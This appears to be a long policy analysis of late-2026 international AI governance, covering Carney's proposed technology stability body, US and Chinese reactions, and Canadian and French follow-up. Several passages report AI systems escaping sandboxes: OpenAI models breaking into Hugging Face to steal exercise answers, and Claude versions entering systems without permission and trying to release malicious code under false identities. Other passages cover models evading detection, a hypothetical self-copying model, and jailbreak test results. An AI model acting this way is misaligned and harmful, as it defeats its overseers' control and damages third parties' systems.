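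Sacks had been making a similar case for almost a year. In October 2025 he wrote on X that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry gets its regulator to serve its interests. Sacks argues that a big AI company asks for expensive safety rules because it can afford to follow them and its smaller competitors can't. Axios reported that he used the phrase again about the frontier AI legislation that Amodei outlined in November 2026.

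The administration also disliked international oversight before Carney made his proposals. In September 2025 Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, spoke to the UN Security Council for less than five minutes. According to the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, his message was that the UN would not dictate American policy on AI.

### The week at the United Nations

On Tuesday 22 September, two days after Carney's remarks, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, Associated Press).

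Trump had more obvious targets in the room, though his remarks could be read as an answer to Carney, who had just proposed both a global body and a group of four. Less than an hour earlier, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had called for "responsible pacing of AI" and more safeguards. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reported that he also wanted a multilateral framework for managing AI's risks. The Brazilian president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, had also called for regulation before Trump spoke. On the same day, Carney and the leaders of 19 other countries called for stronger oversight, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

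Trump allowed for some control of AI. In a transcript published in Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), he promised to be "very careful" and said the Justice Department and other law enforcement agencies would "rein things in" if necessary. He said the government had already used the department "very powerfully" on this subject, but he didn't name a case. A few sentences later, he said the United States would encourage the technology, "not rein it in".

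The Justice Department is an odd choice of safety regulator because prosecutors can punish a company that breaks the law, usually after the harm has occurred, but do not test models before release. Trump had also told the department to challenge the states' AI laws in court.

Trump also said in the speech that American government documents would now call AI "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. The leaders who spoke after him kept saying "artificial intelligence". Many researchers already use "superintelligence" more narrowly, for AI that does not yet exist, so a treaty or joint declaration that used Trump's term would have to make clear whether it covered all AI or only that kind.

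France convened a Security Council meeting on AI the next day, with Altman and Amodei among the speakers. Kratsios, again speaking for the United States, said worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to limit it with a "new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He told allies and partners that Washington wanted them to share in the technology's benefits.

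The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, took the opposite view at the same meeting. He compared AI to the atom and said the international community "must now regulate" it. Three days after Carney's call, two of the four countries he had asked to cooperate disagreed in public about whether the world should regulate AI.

On Thursday 24 September, before his talks with Xi in Washington, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is" (Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026)). He did not explain the phrase. Since he wanted AI to advance quickly, he most likely meant that he wanted no new restrictions on it.

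Trump was clearer on the Saturday, when he told reporters as he left the White House that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and should not cooperate with China on AI. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), a republished *Al Jazeera* report, quotes him as saying, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot".

Yet Washington and Beijing had just agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reported that a day earlier the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had described creating channels of communication on AI as one of the main challenges for the two governments. Trump probably used "integrate" to mean sharing technology. If so, he could reject integration and still accept a hotline like the one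 Washington and Moscow had during the Cold War.

### October and November

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead, with Vance and Bessent as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Trump had proposed an "AI Force" before the Saint-Pierre meeting, so Carney's call can't have prompted that proposal. Slashdot carried a story on 19 September about how it had puzzled the technology industry.

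The choice of an intelligence chief to lead the force suggests that the administration saw AI mainly as a matter of national security. An intelligence chief is well placed to learn about foreign models, theft and cyberattacks, but has little experience judging whether a company has tested its product properly. Bessent's place on the force may matter more to other governments. He had proposed the alert system to the Chinese, so governments wanting something similar would at least know whom to approach.

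Trump's tone softened in early November. He said "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). This was close to what he had said on 13 September, before he started calling the risks a hoax.

But on 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). He also said that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management. The two November statements are compatible if guardrails means light measures that the US government chooses for itself. Unlike in mid-September, he accepted that AI carried some risk, but he was no closer to accepting rules written with other countries.

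### The race with China

Trump's main argument was that AI is a race with one winner, and that rules would slow the leader and give the country behind it time to catch up. He told the UN something close to "Whoever wins super intelligence, wins", and said the United States was leading China "by a lot". On 26 September he went further, saying that people who wanted brakes on AI were trying "to stop our progress".

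If AI does decide which country has the strongest economy and army, even a small delay could hurt the United States. Americans also have reason to doubt that China would keep to a shared rule, because nobody can reliably check. Washington also worried about China's influence on the rules themselves. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards on facial recognition and surveillance.

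But the size of the lead depends on the measure. It is huge in private investment but was small on the Arena leaderboard in March. Either size weakens Trump's argument. If the lead is big, the United States could take a few more weeks for testing and still be ahead. The fear of falling behind makes more sense if the lead is small, but that would contradict the claim that the country is leading "by a lot".

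Trump's argument is also stronger against some kinds of cooperation than others. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", he said, and few governments would give a rival their best models. But Carney hadn't asked for that in his reported remarks, and countries could warn each other about accidents without sharing their models.

Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, argued that Trump's stance contrasted even with Xi's. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) drew the same contrast, because China was not opposed to international oversight within the UN. But a government can easily support oversight in principle, and neither article shows whether China would accept inspectors in its data centres.

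### The cost to growth

At the UN, Trump refused to "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution". The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026) also reported that he again called AI safety warnings a hoax. If the danger is imaginary, any delay only makes people wait longer for new medicines and better-paid work.

Trump argued that the danger was imaginary by comparing it with climate change. He said the people now warning about AI had once claimed that global warming would kill everyone in 12 years. Borenstein checked the 2018 UN report Trump was referring to and found no such claim. The report estimated that the world was 12 years from passing 1.5°C of warming, and later studies put that moment only a few years away. Even if the climate forecasts had been wrong, that would be weak evidence about AI, because the two dangers have different causes and are mostly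 studied by different experts.

There was also recent evidence that AI systems could get out of control. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI program had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. In a brief on the incident published the day before Trump spoke, the UN's scientific panel warned of a slight but real chance of catastrophic and irreversible harm. That is far from a claim that everybody will die, and a government could take the warning seriously without stopping development.

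Henry Hoffmann, chair of the computer science department at the University of Chicago, thought both Trump and Guterres had made the debate less useful, Trump by treating the subject as a "nonissue" and Guterres by treating it as a science-fiction film. He thought people should be arguing about which mechanisms would keep powerful systems under control.

Common rules do not always cost more than having none, since companies may prefer one standard to many. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a version of this argument to business leaders in New York, calling for "a single set of global principles and standards" that would help countries benefit from AI as well as reduce its risks. A common standard could still be bad, and it would be harder to repeal than a national law.

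### The companies' motives

Sacks's suspicion of the AI companies is the administration's most interesting argument, partly because some critics of Trump share it. Large companies do sometimes welcome regulation that hurts their competitors. Gomez, the head of Cohere, had distrusted Amodei's antitrust request for much the same reason.

But a warning can be true whatever the motive behind it. Amodei could want to hold back smaller rivals and also be right that people might lose control of AI. Even if someone had orchestrated Coxon's resignation, that would not change how dangerous the models are. Some people with much less to gain gave similar warnings, including Bengio, who runs a non-profit. He told the Security Council that systems from leading companies had acted against instructions and tried to avoid detection, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation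 on frontier AI* (2026).

Governments can also exempt small companies by applying rules only to the largest models, as California and the EU do. Sacks would have a stronger case against licences or tests that every company had to pay for.

The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, drew a different conclusion from the companies' behaviour, saying they were telling governments that "it cannot be left to them" to prevent disaster. If Sacks is right that the companies act in their own interest, that seems a reason for someone independent to check their work. Sacks and Miliband could disagree about whether AI companies need rules at all, even if they agreed that Anthropic should not write them.

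### Who gets to decide

These arguments rested on an objection to letting foreigners decide. In his UN speech, Trump attacked "globalist bureaucrats who nobody ever elected", and Kratsios had made the same point more politely the year before.

The administration was itself quite ready to restrict AI. In June, within days of Fable's wide release, it issued a directive to Anthropic, an American company, meant to stop foreign nationals from using the company's newest models. In *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney says US AI restrictions underscore risks*, Gillies (2026) described the directive as the government's most significant step so far to limit access to the most advanced models.

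That makes Kratsios's promise to share the benefits less reassuring for Canada and France. They could buy American AI, but Washington would decide when to cut them off. In June, Carney said nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be at fault if they didn't learn the lesson and diversify.

### What the position leaves possible

Carney's wording was vague enough to cover anything from a treaty to a hotline. Washington's position rules out the most ambitious forms of cooperation, but some of the smaller ones fit with what the administration was already doing.

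| What cooperation could involve | Would it fit the US position in late 2026? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Binding international rules for frontier AI | No | Trump rejected them at the UN and again in November |
| A new body with power over AI companies | No | Kratsios opposed any new global structure that would constrain AI |
| A technology stability body without legal power | Probably not | It would still be a new international body, though the United States belongs to the FSB |
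| A voluntary declaration by the four countries | Possibly | The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February |
| Warnings about serious incidents | Yes | Washington proposed such a system to China |
| Joint testing of models | Yes with Canada and France, doubtful with China | The three allies already have a network for it, but Trump did not want to "integrate" with China |
| A narrow agreement against AI-made biological weapons | Possibly | Trump has supported stronger enforcement of the existing ban on biological weapons |

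The technology stability body is the hardest of these to judge. The administration can accept a body that only coordinates, since it takes part in the FSB's work on AI alongside China. But it voted against the members of the UN's scientific panel, which also has no power over anyone. Carney might do better to give the work to an existing organisation, such as the G20. Miliband said Britain would put AI at the centre of the G20's discussions in 2027.

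Technical exchanges are easier. The United States, Canada and France were founding members of a network of AI safety institutes that first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and its members have tested models together. The network continued after Trump returned to office, although it dropped "safety" from its name at the end of 2025. China isn't a member. Engineers could compare ways of measuring whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, leaving each government to decide what to do about the results.

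Biological weapons might be the best subject for a formal agreement. Amodei suggested to the Security Council that all countries could support a ban on using AI to develop them. In September 2025 Trump had told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using AI to check compliance. His proposal would not limit what AI companies may build, but it was his own idea and included a role for the UN.

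The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump Said at the UN Was Important* (2026) gives another reason not to take the speeches too literally. Esther Brimmer, a former US assistant secretary of state, judged that the United States did not seem ready to leave the UN entirely, despite Trump's criticism.

Washington had given no sign that it wanted all four countries to meet, and none of these arrangements requires them to. Canada could take part in most of them without China, and China could join the incident channel even if Canada did not.

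## How did Beijing respond?

The Chinese government does not seem to have answered Carney either. Its foreign ministry takes reporters' questions on most weekdays, but there is no sign that anyone asked about his call at the briefings from 21 to 30 September, and the spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, did not raise it himself. The ministry had already set out its view of who should govern AI when answering questions about other people, and that view is hard to reconcile with a group of four countries.

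The closest thing to a reply came at a Chinese Foreign Ministry briefing on Tuesday 22 September (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 22, 2026*, 2026). A Sky News reporter asked whether China had anything to add after a weekend of commentary about working together on AI governance. That may have included Carney's call, which he made that Sunday, but the reporter did not name him and was mainly interested in the coming talks between Trump and Xi. Guo answered in general terms, saying that China had made its position clear many times and that "parties need to work together" for open and inclusive AI.

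| Briefing | What reporters asked about AI | What Guo answered |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Whether the US military had acted on a false AI report about a Chinese ship | He was not aware of it |
| 22 September | Whether the Trump–Xi summit would produce measures on AI, and whether Washington was acting in good faith | He referred the reporter to other authorities |
| 22 September | The weekend's commentary on AI governance | Parties need to work together |
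| 23 September | Nothing | – |
| 24 September | Whether China had agreed to an AI dialogue and an incident line | He referred the reporter to other authorities |
| 28 September | Whether a US–China dialogue would be enough to govern AI globally | The UN should be the main channel, and China would also keep talking to Washington |
| 29 and 30 September | Nothing | – |

No one raises AI in the transcripts of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's briefings on 23, 29 and 30 September, although the Security Council met on the subject on 23 September. The ministry held no briefings on 25 September (during the Mid-Autumn Festival) or from 1 to 7 October. It sometimes leaves exchanges out of its transcripts, so a question about Carney could have gone unrecorded.

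Guo had good reason to say little that week, because Xi was about to visit Washington. Guo would not even confirm what American officials had already announced about AI, so he was very unlikely to comment on Carney's proposal, which nobody had asked him about.

### The statement of 15 September

Later commentary on Carney's remark quoted a statement the ministry made on 15 September. That statement was about American company leaders and came five days before the Saint-Pierre meeting, so it can't be a response to his call.

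The exchange began a day earlier, when Reuters asked about calls from Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk to slow frontier AI development, and mentioned Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage in AI would threaten US national security. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's briefing of 14 September, Guo replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance.

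Bloomberg asked Guo to elaborate and to say how China judged the risk that someone might use AI to make biological weapons. His answer, in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's transcript of 15 September, was less dismissive. He said that the speed of AI's development made it more important to strengthen safeguards promptly "to prevent it from getting out of control". The American executives had a similar worry. Guo did not endorse a slowdown or mention biological weapons, though he promised to prevent "abuse and misuse" in general.

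According to Xinhua's Chinese report of the statement, Guo called for "true multilateralism" in setting the rules, in which all countries take part and agree on a broadly supported global framework. He said China had always wanted the UN to be the main channel for this work, and that relying only on *gebie guojia* (individual countries) or companies would make a workable solution hard to reach.

The Chinese phrase can mean "a few countries" or "individual countries". The French service of Xinhua, the state news agency, chose the second, narrower meaning. In its *Le développement de l'IA et sa gouvernance exigent la mise en œuvre* (2026), Guo says that no country or company could find effective solutions by itself.

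If Guo meant "a few countries", he was rejecting the kind of group Carney proposed five days later. If he meant that no single country could manage alone, four countries working together might be acceptable. Either way, he objected to relying only on such countries. The four governments could draft a proposal and take it to the UN without contradicting him, but not announce rules for everyone else.

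### Why the list itself is a problem for Beijing

Carney's criterion for the list, being ahead in AI, let him include China, but it is also one the Chinese government says it dislikes.

In June, another ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, said major countries should not own AI and that "contest and rivalry" should not dominate it, according to Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026). On 26 October, Guo said a fairer system of global governance depended on poorer countries becoming more capable together, and that developing countries needed more representation and a stronger voice, according to Xinhua. A club of leading AI nations would not give developing countries that representation or voice.

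China does not apply this principle to everything. The Sichuan outlet Chuanguan News reported that Mao had also called China and the United States two major AI powers that ought to cooperate more. Beijing therefore accepts that the leading countries should settle some issues among themselves. The harder question for Carney was whether Beijing saw any reason to include France and Canada.

The group's makeup would not appeal to China either, because the other three members all belong to NATO. At the UN, China can usually count on support from many developing countries. Trump's quarrels with Canada and Europe have made the three allies less of a bloc than they used to be, but Chinese officials might still expect their American, French and Canadian counterparts to confer beforehand, as allies normally do.

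### The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

On 14 September, the day Carney described his technology stability body to Bloomberg, Chinese authorities released version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework. Guo said the new version updated the classification of AI safety risks and recommended technical countermeasures and broader governance measures.

China published the first version of the framework in September 2024 and the second a year later. Both gave guidance to developers, users and officials but lacked the legal force of the rules on generative AI and on reporting cybersecurity incidents. Such a framework helps people agree on the risks before anyone decides what to ban.

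In the same answer, Guo distinguished between "inherent and secondary risks". An inherent risk comes from the technology itself, such as a chatbot leaking private information from its training data. A secondary risk comes from people using the technology widely. If companies replaced most of their call-centre staff with chatbots, for example, the workers would lose their jobs even if every chatbot worked perfectly.

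Such a classification could help the four governments agree on what counts as a serious incident. Officials could start by comparing China's list of risks with the EU's and California's. They might agree about stolen models and cyberattacks but disagree about speech.

Part of that disagreement is linguistic. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". English speakers tend to use "AI safety" for accidents, misuse and loss of control, while *anquan* can also cover threats to the state and to political stability. Carney wanted AI to be "safe and effective", and a Chinese official could accept that phrase in translation while counting censorship as part of making AI safe.

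### What China proposes instead

China also had its own proposals for international cooperation on AI, mostly about access. Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and the Chinese government has since proposed a new international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. On 31 July 2026, representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed the agreement to establish it, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). In October, Guo invited more countries to join.

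The new organisation is in some tension with China's insistence on the UN as the main channel, though Chinese officials could reply that any country may join and that it would support the UN's work. Beijing already had this organisation to promote when Carney suggested a technology stability body, and governments rarely give up their own projects for another country's.

A week before the Saint-Pierre meeting, Xi proposed an initiative for open-source and inclusive AI at a New Delhi summit of BRICS, a group of emerging economies. China would set up an AI open-source community and a shared cloud platform for BRICS members. China takes over as chair of the group in 2027, which gives it a year to promote the plan. Since 2024, it has also run a programme to help developing countries build their own AI, and it published a progress report in October.

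Guo said the aim was to let every country develop AI independently and to respect its "digital sovereignty". Carney had used similar language at Saint-Pierre, when he said that sovereignty now required secure access to AI. Washington had shown in June that it could switch off Anthropic's models. Open models appeal strongly to countries worried about being cut off, because a government that downloads one can run it on its own computers and the supplier can't switch it off.

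It is also a weakness for safety. A company that discovers its model can help someone make a weapon can withdraw the model if it runs only on the company's own servers, but nobody can withdraw it once thousands of people have downloaded copies. China's two promises, to share AI widely and to keep it "safe, reliable and controllable", therefore conflict for the most capable models. When answering questions that autumn, Guo did not say how China would choose between them.

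### Trump and Xi in Washington

Beijing was willing to deal with Washington directly on AI, and had been since before Carney's call. The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In July 2026 a ministry spokesperson, Lin Jian, said China was ready to carry out what Trump and Xi had agreed on AI, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026).

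Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. At the Chinese Foreign Ministry's briefing on 24 September, The New York Times asked Guo to confirm Bessent's account of a formal AI dialogue with an incident line. Guo referred the reporter to a Chinese summary of the economic talks and to other authorities. Two days later, both governments confirmed the main points.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
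|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November | A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November |
| Accidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
| What to call the technology | The leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence" | China respects the American wording |

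Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese version of the first two points, and Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) gives the American name for the dialogue. The two governments agreed to talk and to have a way of reaching each other when something went wrong. Neither announced a limit on what companies may build or a common test that models must pass.

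Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it threatened humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). That article, a republished Manila Times report, described the visit as more pomp than substance. Xi's phrase would be a good starting point for a common rule. Almost every government says it wants humans to stay in control, but it is hard to decide what a developer must do to ensure that.

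Trump and Xi also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, ABC News reported. The AI channel is best understood alongside that work, as an attempt by two countries that expect to remain rivals to keep an accident from turning into a confrontation. This is a much smaller aim than regulating AI together.

### Did China accept "super intelligence"?

The American and Chinese governments differed over what to call AI. The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). On 26 September a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry to comment on the American account's use of this term instead of "artificial intelligence".

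In a polite reply reported by Xinhua, the spokesperson said that China took the US position seriously and respected the American wording, and that since the technology was still developing, all sides could discuss the matter further and look for consensus. The call for more discussion suggests that China had not agreed to use the term. Two days later, Guo again referred to an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI".

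China probably gave up very little by respecting Trump's term without adopting it. Officials avoided an argument with him over a word and carried on as before. But the episode is a reason for caution about readouts, because just after the same meeting, the two governments gave different impressions even of what the leaders had agreed to call the subject.

### What direct talks mean for France and Canada

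At the Chinese Foreign Ministry's briefing on 28 September, a reporter from Turkey's Anadolu Agency asked whether the US–China dialogue would be a sufficient framework for global AI governance. Guo said China supported the UN as the main channel and was also willing to keep talking to Washington, which he called "an important pathway towards AI for good and for all". He did not say that the dialogue would be sufficient.

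Guo's answer is the clearest account of how Beijing wanted to arrange cooperation on AI. The UN would produce rules for everyone, and China and the United States would deal with their own problems directly. Carney's group would sit somewhere between these two levels. Guo was not asked about such a group, so his answer does not exclude one, but he gave no hint that one was needed.

Direct talks with the United States have advantages for China. Two governments can reach an agreement faster than four, and each has to trust fewer people with sensitive information about its companies' models. An incident channel also works best when the official who answers can act on the problem. The American and Chinese governments can act on problems with most frontier models, while the French and Canadian governments can do so with very few.

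The arrangement is much worse for France and Canada. If a Chinese company discovered that its newest model had copied itself onto rented servers, some of them in Montreal and Paris, Beijing could use the channel to warn Washington. Neither government has announced any duty to pass such a warning on, so Ottawa and Paris would depend on the Americans choosing to tell them. The United States would often tell its allies, but Carney had spent the summer arguing that Canada should not depend on a single supplier for AI, and the same argument applies to warnings about AI accidents.

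The channel could still help Carney in the long run. If it worked, France and Canada could ask to join an existing system with agreed definitions and contact points, which would be easier than persuading four governments to design one. In return, they could share warnings of attacks that began in their networks, which might be visible there first. Beijing and Washington would have to decide whether this information was worth sharing their own warnings more widely.

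Canada and France could also each talk to China separately. That would be closer to how Beijing was already working, and Carney tried it in November.

### Carney and Xi

Carney met Xi on 17 November, around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The day before, EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026) had reported that China's foreign ministry was again calling for international cooperation on AI governance. The subject was convenient for both leaders because neither had to change his public position to agree that more cooperation would be good.

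According to the Canadian readout, as reported in EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026), Carney and Xi recognised AI's potential and risks, and supported safe and responsible development through international cooperation and dialogue. They also said they would strengthen cooperation on global AI governance. The readout does not identify a body to coordinate this work or a timetable for it.

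"Global AI governance" may also have meant different things to the two leaders. The Chinese government normally uses it to mean a system with the UN at its centre and developing countries well represented. Carney had been arguing for a body modelled on the FSB and for cooperation among four leading countries. Both could support the phrase without agreeing on which institution should govern AI, who should belong to it or whether it should have any power.

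EconoTimes does not report that either leader mentioned France, the United States or the group of four. If Carney did propose that format to Xi, the readout's general wording gives no sign that Xi accepted it. The readout is the Canadian government's version, so it would be rash to assume that Beijing would describe the commitment the same way, especially after the confusion over "super intelligence".

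Canada and China were more specific about financial cooperation than about AI. Carney said they had renewed a currency-swap arrangement, which lets each country's central bank borrow the other's currency, and were working to give financial firms more access to each other's markets. The difference is not surprising, because central banks have used swaps for decades and know what they are for, while the two governments had yet to choose a first task for AI.

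Xi's agreement to the general idea was still some progress for Carney. In September, Carney had named China as a necessary partner, and Beijing had not publicly replied. Two months later he discussed the subject with Xi in person, and the next day he used his APEC speech to press for global oversight. Xi also called for cooperation on AI safety that week, while Trump rejected global regulation.

### Does China do what it says?

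In September, China's statements compared well with Washington's, though its practice is more mixed. Gold described the White House and its allies as "lonely" in insisting that AI development must accelerate without government ground rules.

China's record in international forums fits its statements reasonably well. It has backed the UN's scientific panel and most of the summit declarations. Its record is weaker on technical work with other governments. It was absent from the Seoul texts and does not belong to the network of institutes that test models jointly, though that is not entirely its own choice because the United States and its allies founded the network without it.

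Outside tests of Chinese models have been less favorable. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI companies, using a common technique for bypassing safeguards. The most secure DeepSeek model it tested complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The center belongs to a rival government, and the models were old by the time Carney spoke. But a gap that large is hard to explain by bias alone, and it suggests that Chinese regulators had not required models to resist misuse before release.

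The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for stronger AI regulation, graded seven companies on safety in July 2025. It gave both Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, an F, and the highest-graded American company, Anthropic, a C+. The grades depended partly on what companies published about their precautions. The institute acknowledged that this could disadvantage Chinese developers, which have less reason to publish voluntary promises because the state already regulates them.

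## What did Canada and France do next?

In the ten weeks after the Saint-Pierre meeting, Canada and France promoted AI safety mainly with countries other than the United States and China. Carney signed one international declaration the day after the meeting and another in November, at a meeting Macron hosted. Neither declaration is legally binding. There is no sign that either leader tried to bring the four countries together.

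| Date in 2026 | Step | Names the four countries? | Names the technology stability body? | Binds anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | No | No, but it suggests a similar institution | No |
| 22 September | Evan Solomon's talks with G7 ministers | No sign of it | Yes | No |
| 23 September | UN Security Council meeting on AI | No sign of it | No sign of it | No known resolution |
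| 9 November | Paris Call | No | No | No |
| 15 November | Carney's speech in Phnom Penh | Mentions "four countries", apparently without naming them | No sign of it | No |
| 18 November | Carney's APEC speech | Not known | Not known | No |

### The Call for Control

On Monday 21 September, Carney signed a statement that the United States, China and France had not joined. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had launched it, and 22 leaders from 20 countries supported it at publication, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The 22 include two Finns and von der Leyen, who signed for the European Commission.

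The 20 countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The Canadian Press dated the statement to 22 September, the day the Dutch government published it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries that day, so another may have joined overnight.

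The text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), is less than a page long. It makes three requests:

1. Companies should develop open safety procedures, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
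3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that can set standards, "enable verification" and call states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

The third request is close to Carney's technology stability body, though the statement does not name that body. It is more ambitious in one respect, because the institution would bring governments together when a model crossed an agreed threshold. They might agree, for example, to meet once a model could break into well-defended networks on its own. The FSB has no such trigger. But somebody would have to define the thresholds first, and governments had planned to do that at Seoul in 2024, with little progress.

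The word "mandatory" is a little odd in a request to companies, because only a government can make a test mandatory. Carney's government had not done so, even for Cohere.

The signatories also have few frontier developers between them, so mandatory testing would apply mostly to companies in the United States and China, whose governments had not signed. The 20 countries could still make the tests a condition of selling in their markets, much as the EU does for the largest models.

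Stanciuc reported that Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed either. Burnham, the British prime minister, had said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20, so he may have preferred to wait. France's absence is harder to explain. EU law can't have been the obstacle, because Germany, Spain and the Commission all signed. One guess is that France wanted a text of its own, since it was about to preside over a UN meeting on the same subject.

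### Solomon's talks

Meanwhile, Solomon was trying to interest other governments in the body Carney had proposed. On 22 September he said he had spoken to his G7 counterparts that day about setting up an international "technology stability board", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). He had also discussed AI safety with other G20 countries the previous Friday, two days before Carney spoke at Saint-Pierre.

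All four countries belong to the G20, so Solomon may already have raised the subject with American and Chinese officials, though the report does not identify which countries he spoke to. China is not in the G7, so the one conversation that definitely covered the board did not include a country Carney had called a necessary partner two days earlier.

Solomon was more specific than Carney about the board's job, saying it would evaluate AI models "for testing before they are released". This could mean that the board would test models itself or decide which ones national institutes should test. Testing them itself would require laboratories, expert staff and access to companies' unreleased models, and would make the board quite unlike the FSB, which does not inspect banks. Choosing models for national institutes to test would be cheaper and closer to what Carney had described.

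On 23 September, shortly after the government had placed Canada among the world's four AI leaders, reporters asked Solomon whether the country was leading these efforts. The Canadian Press reported that he pointed to domestic work instead, and it concluded that the government did not seem to be taking a leading role internationally. Solomon did say that Canada was "absolutely advocating alongside our partners" for regulation on AI safety and reliability.

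Solomon's talks are the last clear news of the technology stability body. In November, Carney complained that the world had no system for governing AI, which implied that the body did not exist yet. There is no sign that anyone had created it by early December.

### The Security Council

France held the presidency of the Security Council in September and called a meeting on AI for the 23rd. Barrot, the foreign minister, explained the decision five weeks later in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026), an article in the magazine Le Grand Continent. He wrote that serious accidents had happened that summer even though the companies involved had promised to secure their models better.

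The first was the break-in at Hugging Face, from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI's models were working on an exercise, supposedly without internet access. They got around the barriers, entered Hugging Face's platform and stole the answers. In the second group of accidents, several versions of Anthropic's Claude that were also supposed to be offline entered a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code using false identities.

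Barrot thought it would be naive to assume that governments knew about every such accident, which is a good argument for making companies report them. His account also gives reason to doubt voluntary promises, since he said the companies had made some before the accidents.

Barrot summoned Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, so the Council heard from both the victim of the July break-in and the company responsible for it. Altman attended in person and the other two by video.

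Yoshua Bengio's address supported Barrot's case with a warning about AI systems that disobey instructions and try to avoid detection. Bengio is Canadian, and Canada had just agreed to help fund LawZero, but nothing suggests he was speaking for Carney's government.

The Security Council was the most powerful body in which Canada and France raised AI that autumn, because it can adopt resolutions that bind every UN member. Three of Carney's four countries, the United States, China and France, have permanent seats and a veto. The United States opposed any new global structure, so a binding resolution was out of reach, and the meeting does not seem to have produced any resolution. Barrot called the meeting the first stage of an international effort to regulate AI that would take time but was "irreversible".

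### Macron's two aims

In his own remarks at the UN, Macron reportedly called for AI infrastructure independent of the United States and China. This is compatible with Carney's call, but Carney wanted the two superpowers as partners in making AI safe, while Macron wanted to depend on them less. Macron's statement of 8 October, which named the same four countries, was likewise about which countries were competing in AI.

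On 14 October, Macron devoted an entire defence council to AI, according to Loupia (2026), in *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace*. A defence council is a private meeting of the president with senior ministers and security officials, so it is not known whether anyone brought up the four countries or Carney's body.

France was slower to change its laws. Loupia pointed out that new security duties for French companies depended on a cybersecurity bill that the National Assembly had still not debated in full session, nearly two years after the EU's deadline. The bill covers network security in general rather than frontier AI. But companies with weak defences are easier targets for the kind of AI-assisted attack that worried Macron's government, and France could address that weakness without agreement from the United States or China.

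### The Paris Call

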